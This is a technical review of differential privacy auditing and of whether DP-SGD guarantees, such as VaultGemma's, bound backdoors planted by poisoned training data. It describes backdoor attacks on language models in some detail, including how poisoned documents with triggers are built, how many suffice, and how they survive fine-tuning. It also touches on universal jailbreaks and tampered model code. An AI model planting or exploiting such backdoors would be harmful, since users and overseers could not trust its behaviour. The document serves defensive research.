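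Some of the gap comes from the method itself. Steinke and colleagues simulated 100,000 canaries whose scores carried Gaussian noise, for which the exact epsilon is 4.38 at δ = 10^-5. Their best lower bound was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510, even though they knew exactly how the noise worked. Their theorem has to allow for strange algorithms that, on rare occasions, leak many canaries at once, and this multiplies the effect of δ by a hundred or a thousand. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) obtained tight bounds for Gaussian noise and other standard methods by using the whole curve of possible error rates instead of a single pair of epsilon and δ.

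A better formula cannot remove every gap, however. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove this with toy algorithms that have no privacy at all (ε is infinite) but still do well in a one-run audit:

- **Name and Shame** publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor learns everything about that record and nothing about the rest, so with many guesses the accuracy approaches 50%.
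- **XOR** publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd or even. Someone who knows all the other bits can work out the last one, but an auditor who has randomised them all learns nothing about any single bit.
- **All or Nothing** publishes the whole dataset with probability p, and otherwise publishes nothing. The best possible accuracy is 1/2 + p/2 on average.

The main concern for DP-SGD is XOR-like interference, in which canaries obscure one another because the algorithm adds the gradients of many examples together. Training repeatedly with a single canary avoids this problem. In theory, the estimate from this older method approaches the true epsilon as the number of runs grows, provided the auditor has chosen the best canary and the best test.

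Keinan and colleagues point out that All or Nothing is a problem for any audit with a limited number of runs. If p = 0.001 and an auditor runs the algorithm 1,000 times with the canary, there is a 37% chance of never seeing a leak. Even if one leak appears, the lower confidence limit on TPR is about 0.00005 and the upper limit on FPR is about 0.003, so the formula gives no positive bound. The audit therefore finds nothing wrong, although the algorithm's true delta is at least 0.001, a hundred times the 10^-5 that these audits typically assume.

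### Better canaries

Early one-run audits mostly used random or mislabelled images as canaries. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) optimise the canaries instead. They train a small network, calculate how changing each canary's pixels would affect the audit's ability to detect the canaries after training, adjust the pixels to improve detection, and repeat. In some settings, the resulting bounds were more than twice as high as those from the usual canaries. Although the canaries were optimised on a small network trained without DP-SGD, they also improved audits of larger networks trained with it.

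*Detectability without Interference* (2026) tries to make canaries that are easy to detect but don't obscure one another. On CIFAR-10 at a theoretical ε of 10, two versions of the method gave average lower bounds of 0.72 and 0.98, with wide variation between runs. The optimised canaries of Boglioni and colleagues did about equally well, and both kinds clearly beat random and mislabelled images. At ε = 1, every kind of canary gave a bound close to zero. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) instead improves the statistics, by adding up the auditor's observations of the canaries throughout training and modelling the total as Gaussian. This gave better bounds in its experiments but requires access to the intermediate training steps, which outsiders usually don't have.

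In 2026 there was still a large gap between the leakage that one-run audits detected and the theoretical limit. Either DP-SGD leaks much less in these settings than the proof allows, or the canaries are still too weak. It is risky to assume the first explanation, because audits on CIFAR-10 looked similarly reassuring until experiments with worst-case starting weights revealed more leakage.

### Failed audits

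The strongest conclusion an audit can support is that a claimed guarantee is false. If the lower bound is reliably above the claimed epsilon, the proof, the software or the description of what was proved must contain a mistake. Such mistakes are common. Xiang and colleagues list published uses of a well-known private algorithm that were not private as claimed, a refinement of DP-SGD whose impressive performance depended on an incorrect analysis, and errors involving random seeds and floating-point arithmetic. Annamalai and De Cristofaro cite bugs in several implementations of DP-SGD. One was in an example for Google's JAX library, where the code reused random-number keys. The proof requires fresh noise at every step, so reusing keys can break the guarantee while the model appears to train normally.

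A measurement can also exceed the theoretical epsilon by chance. In one of Annamalai and De Cristofaro's experiments, the highest of five measurements was 1.37 at a theoretical epsilon of 1, and 4.28 at a theoretical epsilon of 4. They did not treat these as violations, because the excess was within the normal variation between runs. Repeating an audit many times and reporting only the highest value would eventually appear to refute a correct guarantee.

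The audit also has to use the same definition of neighbouring datasets as the proof. *Beyond Membership* (2025) audits networks by swapping one canary for another, although the reported epsilon covers only adding or removing an example. For networks trained on the purchase records, the measured leakage was higher than the reported epsilon. This can happen without any bug, because replacing an example with one whose gradient points in the opposite direction can change the sum of clipped gradients by 2C, twice as much as removing it. The add-or-remove guarantee was true, but its epsilon was too low for an attacker who wants to know which of two values a record contains.

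### Passed audits

A passed audit is much weaker evidence. The true epsilon is the largest value that any pair of neighbouring datasets and any test could reveal, but an audit tries only one or a few pairs and the tests the auditor thought of. Apart from sampling error, its result is therefore at most the true value, and a better canary might still raise it. Auditors can't solve this by trying every pair and every test. Jagielski and colleagues cite a 2018 result that finding an algorithm's exact privacy level from its outputs alone is impractical.

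In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) show how far apart the theoretical and audited bounds can be. They add a filter to DP-SGD that regularly drops the examples with the most extreme gradients in each class. This removes at most about 10% of the training data and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. They prove that neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering, so the theoretical epsilon stays the same. But at a theoretical epsilon of 10, the ClipBKD audit measured an epsilon of 3.46 on MNIST without the filter and 0 with it. On CIFAR-10, the measurement fell from 2.93 to 0.

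The filter removes the unusual examples that auditors use as canaries. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either the true leakage is smaller than the theory predicts or existing audits have a blind spot. They also tried to beat their own filter with two attacks in which the auditor could set gradients directly. In the first, the auditor inserted 500 canaries with gradients just small enough to escape the filter. The measured epsilon was 27.26 with or without the filter, the maximum their method can measure with 400 models. This figure applies to all 500 canaries together, so it does not contradict the proved limit of 10 for one. The second attack used two groups of canaries whose gradients cancelled each other out. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, which raised the measured epsilon from 4.43 to 27.26. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the second attack with real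 inputs instead of hand-made gradients, so it may not be a practical threat. But it shows that a defence can pass a series of audits and still increase the leakage measured by another.

Unlike that case, HAMP, a defence published in 2024, had no proof behind it. It trains a model to be less confident and then replaces its confidence scores with scores taken from random images, so an attacker learns nothing from how sure the model is. Later researchers showed the model 18 shifted and mirrored versions of an image and recorded only whether it chose the right label each time. Modi and colleagues repeated this attack on mislabelled canaries and found that HAMP had hidden one sign of memorisation without preventing it. The attack identified 28.5% of the canaries in the training data while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of those that were not.

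Most language models, like HAMP, are trained without differential privacy and have no proved epsilon. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, develop canaries mainly for such models. They use a language model to write texts that resemble the private data, with a high temperature setting to make its word choices more random. They add 3,000 of these canaries to a collection of emails, hold out another 3,000 for comparison, and fine-tune a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the combined data. One test measures how much fine-tuning increases the probability the model assigns to each text. Another gives the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and checks whether it can produce the next ten.

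The outcome depends heavily on the canary. One that is too ordinary has little detectable effect on the model. One made of random tokens may be too strange for the model to learn when, as is common, fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Mitchell and colleagues found that the best level of randomness for memorisation rose with the number of added parameters, and was lower for reconstructing text than for detecting that it had been in the training data. An auditor could therefore choose canaries that work well for detection, find that the model cannot complete them, and wrongly conclude that it cannot complete anything else.

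Mitchell and colleagues reasonably say that a model which withstands strong simulated attacks deserves more confidence. For a model trained without differential privacy, that confidence is justified only to the extent that the canaries resemble the text that needs protecting and the simulated attacks resemble real ones. A developer could extract none of the 3,000 canaries and still have no upper limit on the chance that someone with a different prompt extracts a customer's password.

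## How far does the privacy guarantee carry over to planted backdoors?

A certificate against backdoors needs an upper limit, so it has to start from a proven epsilon rather than the lower value an audit measures. The differential privacy inequality covers every set of models, including the set of models that misbehave on a particular trigger, so it limits how much an attacker who controls a few training examples can raise the chance of a backdoor. The limit depends on how many examples the attacker controls and how likely the behaviour would have been without them.

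### One poisoned example at a time

Let t be a trigger, such as "Quartz ledger:", and let S be the set of models that misbehave when t is in the prompt. A model misbehaves if it meets a fixed threshold, such as agreeing with the user's wrong guess on at least 90% of triggered questions. Let D_0 be the training data without the attacker's k poisoned examples, and D_k the data with all of them. The baseline p0 is the probability that training on D_0 gives a model in S.

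D_0 and D_k are not neighbouring datasets unless k is 1. But a chain of datasets D_0, D_1, ..., D_k connects them, in which each has one more poisoned example than the one before. Write p_j for the chance that training on D_j gives a model in S. The inequality applies at every link:

p_j ≤ e^ε · p_(j−1) + δ

After two links, p_2 ≤ e^(2ε) · p0 + e^ε · δ + δ. After k links the delta terms form a geometric series, and the result is

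p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p0 + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

This bound applies group privacy to a backdoor. The intermediate datasets in the chain from the clean dataset to the poisoned one exist only in the proof, so nobody has to train on them. The proof assumes nothing about what the poisoned examples contain, so the bound holds even for the best examples an attacker could write.

### The theorem of Ma, Zhu and Hsu

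Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a more general bound that covers other kinds of poisoning too. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the training algorithm, but not the random noise that the algorithm will draw, and may change, add or delete up to k items. A cost function C scores every possible model by how far it falls short of what the attacker wants. J is the average cost over the training noise, and the attacker tries to make it as low as possible. If C always lies between −C̄ and 0, then for any dataset D̃ within k changes of D,

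J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) · (J(D) − C̄δ/(e^ε − 1)) + C̄δ/(e^ε − 1)

The backdoor bound follows from setting C to −1 for models in S and 0 for all others. Then J(D) is −p0, J(D̃) is −p_k and C̄ is 1, and changing the signs gives the formula above. C can also take values between −1 and 0. If C is minus the model's attack success rate, the theorem limits the average attack success rate over training runs, and there is no need to choose a threshold for what counts as misbehaviour.

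Ma and colleagues also turn the theorem around to find how many items an attacker must change. In terms of probabilities, raising the chance of a backdoor from p0 to some target p* takes at least

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln[ ((e^ε − 1) · p* + δ) / ((e^ε − 1) · p0 + δ) ]

items, rounded up. When δ is zero this is just ln(p*/p0)/ε, because each item multiplies the chance by at most e^ε. The attacker needs at least this many items, but the theorem does not show that this many would be enough. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues attacked two older private methods, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished model. The attacks worked once they could poison enough items, though not as well as the theory allows. It is unclear how much of that gap is real protection and how much is weakness in the attacks.

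Statisticians have long known a rougher form of this result, that a differentially private estimate withstands changes to about 1/ε data points. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, call it folklore and trace it to a 2009 paper by Dwork and Lei. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, use the same chain of datasets to show that a method with a small chance p0 of failing on clean data withstands changes to more points, up to about ln(1/p0)/ε, if delta is correspondingly small.

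### The bound for VaultGemma

VaultGemma's guarantee has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10^-10 for one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table shows the limit on the chance of a backdoor when p0 is one in a billion and when it is zero.

| Poisoned sequences (k) | Limit if p0 = 10^-9 | Limit if p0 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 × 10^-9 | 1.1 × 10^-10 |
| 5 | 2.2 × 10^-5 | 3.8 × 10^-7 |
| 7 | 0.0012 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.008 |
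| 11 | above 1 | 0.06 |
| 12 | above 1 | 0.46 |
| 13 | above 1 | above 1 |

This is a strong guarantee for up to about seven sequences. At ten it allows roughly even odds of a backdoor, and from eleven the bound is at least 1, so it gives no information. From thirteen the delta term alone is above 1, so the bound gives no information whatever p0 is. Making p0 a thousand times smaller therefore raises the number of sequences an attacker needs for even odds only from eleven to thirteen.

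The same epsilon and delta give a slightly lower limit if the inequality is also applied to the opposite event, that training produces a model without the backdoor. With p0 = 10^-9, the limit falls to 93% for eleven sequences and 99% for twelve. A theorem in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the best limit possible from such a chain and shows that, in general, it cannot be improved without knowing more about the training procedure.

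Ten sequences may come from fewer than ten different documents, because the training data contain up to seven copies of some documents. If an attacker's short document appeared seven times, it would occupy at least seven sequences, and the limit for that document alone would be 0.12%. Two such documents would fill fourteen sequences, more than the formula covers. For most sources, the developers included fewer than three copies. At two copies each, five short documents would fill ten sequences and six would fill twelve.

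The definition of neighbouring datasets also determines what p0 means here. The accounting in *VaultGemma* uses "zeroing-out" adjacency, in which one sequence is replaced with a blank to form the neighbouring dataset. D_0 is therefore the actual training data with the poisoned sequences blanked out. If an attacker edits an existing web page, the bound counts one change per affected sequence as long as p0 refers to a model that never saw the page. Comparing with a model that saw the original page would take two changes per sequence, one to blank it and one to restore the original text.

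For the formula to cover the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant backdoors, epsilon would have to be about 0.08 and delta well below VaultGemma's, even if each document filled only one sequence. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive bad data, often aims to tolerate much more corruption. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) contrasts methods that tolerate corruption of a constant fraction of the data with differential privacy, which mainly concerns one changed point. The robust methods can tolerate more because they assume that the uncorrupted data are well behaved, whereas a privacy guarantee must hold for every dataset. A thousandth of VaultGemma's training data is about 12.7 million sequences, so covering even that fraction with the privacy formula at ε = 2 would require a baseline below e^(−25,000,000).

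A developer can't easily lower the baseline by repeating the training either. Running a randomised algorithm several times and taking the majority answer makes errors rarer, but Georgiev and Hopkins point out that naively repeating a private algorithm leaks more about the data with each run. Every extra run raises epsilon, which increases the factor by which each poisoned sequence can multiply the baseline.

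### Accounting for the whole group

The chain is loose because it uses only epsilon and delta. An epsilon of 2 must cover rare training runs in which the noise happens to leave one sequence unusually exposed. Most runs reveal much less, but the chain still applies the full factor of 7.4 for each sequence. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, instead analyses all k examples together. The number of them that land in a given batch follows a binomial distribution with k trials and sampling probability q. Their combined effect on the sum of clipped gradients is at most that number times the clipping limit C. At each step an observer must therefore distinguish plain Gaussian noise from the same noise shifted by this random amount. Software can numerically combine the privacy losses from all the steps.

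For VaultGemma, the shift is almost always zero. Ten poisoned sequences would appear about 41 times in total over the 100,000 steps, and there is less than a 1% chance that even one batch would contain two of them. Ganesh proves that the analysis is tight, meaning that if the observer sees every step, it gives the exact privacy loss for some dataset and error function. In one of the paper's examples, with 2,000 steps and a 1% sampling probability, a widely used software library returned an infinite epsilon for groups of nine or more, because it applied the standard group rule, which required a single-example delta too small for the library to handle.

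A backdoor certificate requires the highest probability that an event with baseline p0 can reach when k examples change. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, call this the blow-up function. They note that it can in principle be computed for DP-SGD, even for groups, but found the calculation so unstable in some settings that the safely rounded answer was useless. They then used a looser but more stable bound based on the average privacy loss.

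A rough estimate for VaultGemma is possible by hand. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* measures privacy by a number μ: telling neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of width 1 whose centres are μ apart. For a group of k examples the distance becomes at most kμ. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives an approximation for DP-SGD, based on the central limit theorem:

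μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

VaultGemma's published settings are T = 100,000 and σ = 0.614, and they imply q ≈ 0.000041, which gives μ ≈ 0.047. The limit on the chance of a backdoor is then

p_k ≤ Φ(k · μ − z0)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z0 is how many standard deviations out an event of probability p0 lies. A one-in-a-billion event lies 6.0 standard deviations out, and each poisoned sequence moves it 0.047 closer. By this estimate the limit is about 9% for 100 poisoned sequences and reaches one half at around 130. At 250 it is indistinguishable from 1.

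This is an approximation, not a proved limit. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) notes that this is true of central-limit figures in general, and that they can be inaccurate when there are few training steps. VaultGemma has many steps, but any one sequence takes part in only about four of them. For a single sequence, the approximation gives ε ≈ 0.26 where exact accounting gives 2.0, so it is too inaccurate to use for a handful of sequences. It should be more accurate for 130 sequences, which take part in about 530 steps, but even then it indicates only the order of magnitude. Better accounting might therefore raise the limit from ten sequences to around a hundred, but not to several hundred.

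Group accounting has produced certificates for small image classifiers. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats each mix of additions and removals separately, since an attacker who adds 100 images poses a different problem from one who removes 100. This gives stronger guarantees than a single bound for any 100 changes. The paper also points out that an earlier certificate for DP-SGD ignored how the possible shift in the gradients grows with the number of poisoned examples. Its experiments use handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The certificates apply to the majority prediction over many trained models. The developer has to train these models to estimate the probabilities, which a company that trains a single large language model cannot do.

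### A trigger fixed before training

So far the trigger t has been a single string that the attacker chose before training. The bound is useful only if p0 is small for that string, and differential privacy does not help establish this.

A developer could estimate an upper limit on p0 by training many models on data known to be clean and counting how many have the backdoor. If none of 1,000 models had it, the 95% upper limit on p0 would be about 0.003. Under VaultGemma's guarantee, the probability of a backdoor would then be at most 2.2% with one poisoned sequence and 16% with two, but the bound would give no information with three. Showing that p0 is below one in a billion this way would require about three billion models.

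A better argument relies on the trigger being arbitrary, just as the analysis of data extraction relies on the secret being random. Suppose the attacker picks the phrase at random from N possibilities, independently of the rest of the training data. A model trained without the poisoned examples cannot have learned which phrase was picked. Averaged over the attacker's choice, p0 is then the average share of the N phrases that would trigger the behaviour in such a model. Khilar's model has about 5.8 × 10^18 possible four-token phrases, so if only a few billion of them made a clean model agree with wrong guesses, p0 would be around one in a billion.

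This argument doesn't cover triggers that already mean something. The rest of the training data may link a date or a military address to a particular kind of answer, and then p0 could be much higher. The attacker could also pick a phrase that works on clean models, but that phrase would work without any poisoning. A limit on the poisoned data's influence is worth having when p0 is tiny, because that is when the attacker needs the data.

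### Some trigger, anywhere

A developer who wants to certify that a model has no hidden triggered behaviour is asking for more than a limit for each trigger. These two claims are different:

- For every trigger t, the chance that training gives a model that misbehaves on t is small.
- The chance that training gives a model that misbehaves on at least one trigger is small.

An attacker who has to choose the trigger before training will almost certainly fail, just as any lottery ticket chosen in advance will almost certainly lose. But somebody usually wins the lottery, and some input may likewise trigger unwanted behaviour. An attacker who can study the finished model before choosing an input can search for one that works, like someone who buys a ticket after seeing the winning numbers.

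The differential privacy inequality still applies to the second claim, with S as the set of models that have at least one working trigger. But p0 is then the chance that a model trained on clean data has a working trigger, which is probably close to 1 for most kinds of misbehaviour. At ε = 2, the formula gives no information once p0 is above about 13.5%, even for a single poisoned sequence.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for such triggers in 56 normally trained models published online. Most were image classifiers, and 14 were language models. They counted a single fixed change as a natural backdoor if it made the model misclassify most inputs of the targeted kind, while a person would still classify them correctly. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch of about 22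 by 22 pixels sent 94% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong category. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could change the result for 90% of the test reviews.

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the model's design and training method. They studied models much smaller and simpler than a chatbot, but chatbots have a similar weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether people can make AI systems ignore their safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. It also reported that jailbreaks were taking experts longer to find for some models.

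More recent systems have done better. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports tests of four leading models in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. This shows that working inputs have become harder to find, but a limited search can't show that none exist. A certificate for all triggers would need p0 to be small for the event that any such input exists, however much it would cost to find.

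Over unrestricted prompts, the second claim can be false for trivial reasons. If a user asks a model to pretend that the capital of Peru is Quito, a model that follows instructions will say so. Excluding prompts that openly request the behaviour isn't enough, because a prompt can also make the request in code or spread it over several turns. The claim would need a definition that separates hidden triggers from ordinary instructions, and evidence that clean models almost never have an input that counts as a hidden trigger. The natural backdoors found by Tao and colleagues suggest that such evidence would be hard to get, because a word like "tomatoes" is not a request for a bad review.

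### A list of candidate triggers

Between one trigger and all possible triggers, a developer could try to certify a finite list. The tool for this is the union bound: the chance that at least one of N events happens is no more than the sum of their chances. If each of N candidate triggers has a baseline of at most p0, the chance that a clean model responds to any of them is at most N · p0. Applying the chain to that combined event gives

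P(some trigger on the list works) ≤ e^(kε) · N · p0 + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Adding up the baselines before applying the chain, as here, is better than adding up the N finished bounds, which would also multiply the delta term by N.

VaultGemma's vocabulary has 256,128 tokens, so there are 256,128 possible one-token triggers. If p0 is one in a billion for each, the combined baseline is about 0.026%. The bound is then 0.19% for one poisoned sequence, 1.4% for two, 10% for three and 76% for four. From five onwards it exceeds 100% and gives no information. There are about 66 billion two-token triggers, so for those N · p0 is about 66, well above 1, and the bound gives no information even before the attacker has poisoned anything.

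The sum of the baselines is the average number of triggers on the list that would work on a clean model. The certificate is therefore useful only if that average is far below 1. Limiting the list to one-token triggers doesn't guarantee this, because the single word "tomatoes" worked on a model that nobody had poisoned. If one token on the list reliably had the same effect on clean models, the combined baseline would be at least 1, and the bound would rule nothing out for the whole list. The developer would have to find and remove that token before certifying the others.

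## How many poisoned documents make a backdoor, and does private training stop it?

VaultGemma's guarantee stops limiting an attacker at about ten poisoned sequences, so its usefulness depends on how many sequences a backdoor needs. Earlier research assumed that attackers control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents could create a backdoor instead.

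### 250 documents

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

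Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. This attack is crude, but researchers can measure it in a model that has only been pretrained. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

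The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. It still worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, which saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the larger model's training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smaller one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour when they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. It needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

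Fine-tuning took fewer examples. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the fine-tuning set. With 30 poisoned examples, the curve gives a success rate of about 80% for a set of 1,000 and 76% for a set of 100,000. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well, but the raw results also show that n has little effect. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, mattered more than n. At a high learning rate 20 poisoned examples were enough, while a low one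 required 90.

The backdoors faded with further training, but at different rates. In Pythia, the attack success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more steps on clean text. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the rate close to zero. Training that directly contradicted the backdoor worked faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the rate to below 30%. Souly and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown an attack that survives realistic safety training. They also tested only simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more poisoned documents.

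### The same attack in VaultGemma's units

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Placed consecutively, they would fill about 410 of VaultGemma's 1,024-token sequences. Scattered through the training data, each would overlap 2.6 sequences on average, for a total of about 660 sequences. These counts would change slightly with VaultGemma's tokenizer, which would split the text a little differently. The table compares them with the limits for a behaviour whose baseline probability is one in a billion.

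| | Sequences of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|
| Proved bound gives no information | from 11 |
| Rough estimate with better accounting reaches even odds | about 130 |
| 100 documents, which failed under ordinary training | 164 to 264 |
| 250 documents, which worked under ordinary training | 410 to 660 |

The proved bound covers ten sequences, which correspond to between four and six of these documents. The attack that worked, the best-measured one on pretraining, was at least forty times larger. An attack small enough for the bound to cover would almost certainly have failed even without private training. The bound still has some value because it applies to every possible attack, and someone may find one much more efficient than random gibberish.

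### Early tests on image classifiers

DP-SGD might still stop backdoors that its guarantee doesn't cover. Most experiments on this question date from 2020 to 2023 and used models far smaller than today's language models.

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) focused on gradients rather than the privacy guarantee. In classifiers of clothing photographs, they found that poisoned examples usually had larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions, and that these differences grew as the poisoning got stronger. DP-SGD ought to weaken many kinds of poisoning, because clipping reduces the difference in size and noise obscures the difference in direction.

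They tested this on customers' purchase records, clothing photographs and CIFAR-10. DP-SGD halved the loss of accuracy from randomly mislabelled examples. It stopped an attack that used a single poisoned example to get one chosen image misclassified, and attackers who used several needed more of them. It did little against one strong attack on overall accuracy, but they considered that attack unrealistic. Much of this protection appeared with so little noise that the privacy guarantee was meaningless. These main tests did not involve triggers. Goldblum and colleagues cited the study as evidence that DP-SGD succeeds against poisoning, while later researchers found its results on backdoors unpromising.

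In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) changed the training images instead of the gradients. They planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers with a 4-by-4-pixel patch. When they put the patch on 10% of the images in the target class, the attack succeeded 45.6% of the time. CutMix, a standard technique that pastes part of one training image onto another, reduced this to 7.0%. With the patch on every image in the class, CutMix reduced the success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%. Mixup, which averages whole images, reduced the rate to 23.9% when 10% of the images had the patch, but did not reduce it when every image had the patch.

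None of these backdoor tests added noise, so they came with no privacy guarantee. Borgnia and colleagues then proved that adding noise to averages of k images gives an epsilon at least k times smaller than adding the same noise to single images. They tested averaging with noise on a different attack, which makes the model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger. That attack succeeded 86.25% of the time against DP-SGD, but their version of DP-SGD clipped whole batches instead of single examples, so DP-SGD's privacy proof did not apply to it.

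Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) tested backdoors directly in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* They put a small patch on half of the images in one class and gave those images the label of another class. For CIFAR-10, they processed the images with an existing network and trained only a small classifier on its output. Without a defence, accuracy was 91.24% and the attack success rate was 98.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.92% and 100% on handwritten digits.

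They compared DP-SGD with three other methods. ALIBI and LP-2ST add randomness only to the labels, so they guarantee privacy for the labels but not the images. PATE trains many separate models on different parts of the data and has them vote on the labels used to train a final model. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached on CIFAR-10 while keeping the attack success rate at or below 1%. For these results, the patch was on 10% of the class instead of half.

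| Method | Epsilon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.67% |
| ALIBI | 2 (labels only) | 89.53% |
| LP-2ST | 0.9 (labels only) | 79.9% |
| PATE without noise | infinite | 85.02% |

DP-SGD blocked this weaker backdoor and lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. The smaller dose of poison may partly explain this result, since even the undefended classifiers of Borgnia and colleagues resisted a similar dose more than half the time. When Razmi and colleagues kept epsilon at 1 and poisoned more of the class, the attack success rate rose again.

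Their results also cast doubt on whether differential privacy was responsible. Across the full range of tests, PATE did best with its noise switched off, when it had no privacy guarantee. Its protection came from dividing the data and accepting a label only when nearly all the models agreed. With DP-SGD, the attack success rate changed with the clipping limit, the learning rate and the type of optimiser, even when the noise multiplier stayed the same. Epsilon does not depend on those settings, so two models can have the same guarantee and resist the same backdoor to very different degrees.

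### Why the tests look better than the proof

Razmi and colleagues used DP-SGD with ε = 2 and δ = 10^-5. At these settings, the group privacy bound gives no information once seven or more images are poisoned, whatever the baseline. Yet the backdoor almost never worked on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, which is 10% of a class.

Borgnia and colleagues noticed the same gap and gave a likely reason: the guarantee covers the worst case, which rarely occurs. In VaultGemma's training, the 410 sequences would appear about 1,670 times. In the worst case, every appearance would push the parameters in the same direction by the full clipping limit C, for a total of 1,670C. The noise in that direction would total about 0.614 × √100,000 × C, or 194C. (This calculation treats every step as equally important, which real optimisers do not.) An attacker who achieved this alignment would produce a signal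 more than eight times the noise, so no proof could exclude such a backdoor. But real poisoned documents push in partly different directions, and their gradients shrink as the model learns the pattern. If only a tenth of the total push went in one consistent direction, it would be smaller than the noise.

The bound also has to hold for an observer who sees every training step, and the formula for k examples is loose even in the worst case. For all three reasons, the true protection could be much stronger than the proved protection, but we can't determine from them how much stronger.

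A low attack success rate applies only to the attack that was tested. In Borgnia and colleagues' tests of their own defence, averaging four images at a time cut the success rate of the attack on chosen images to 5%, but the rate rose to 55% when the attacker knew about the averaging and designed the poisoned images to survive it. Jagielski and colleagues' ClipBKD audit showed that attacks can be adapted to DP-SGD too, but Razmi and colleagues tested DP-SGD only against the standard patch.

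In their private training experiments, the attack success rate also broke from its usual pattern when the learning rate was low, the noise was strong and the clipping limit was small. They suspect that the model could barely learn what ordinary images look like, but still picked up the patch because it was striking and always the same. If so, adding noise could destroy useful learning before it destroys the backdoor.

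### Tests on language models

No one appears to have published a test of DP-SGD against a backdoor planted in a generative language model through poisoned documents. Razmi and colleagues cite a 2021 study of differential privacy against poisoning, but it covers text classifiers, which only sort text into categories. The secrets that Du and colleagues planted are closer to a backdoor, because a model that completes a sentence with a secret code has also learned a fixed response to a particular input. Private fine-tuning greatly weakened that response, but Du and colleagues wanted to measure privacy, so they did not choose the text to survive clipping and noise.

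*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a deliberate trigger. In this attack, tampered model code made a language model memorise secrets during fine-tuning. DP-SGD with ε = 4 cut the attack's success rate from over 98% to zero, but it also removed more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning on tasks that depended on it. The tampered code could also have switched DP-SGD off.

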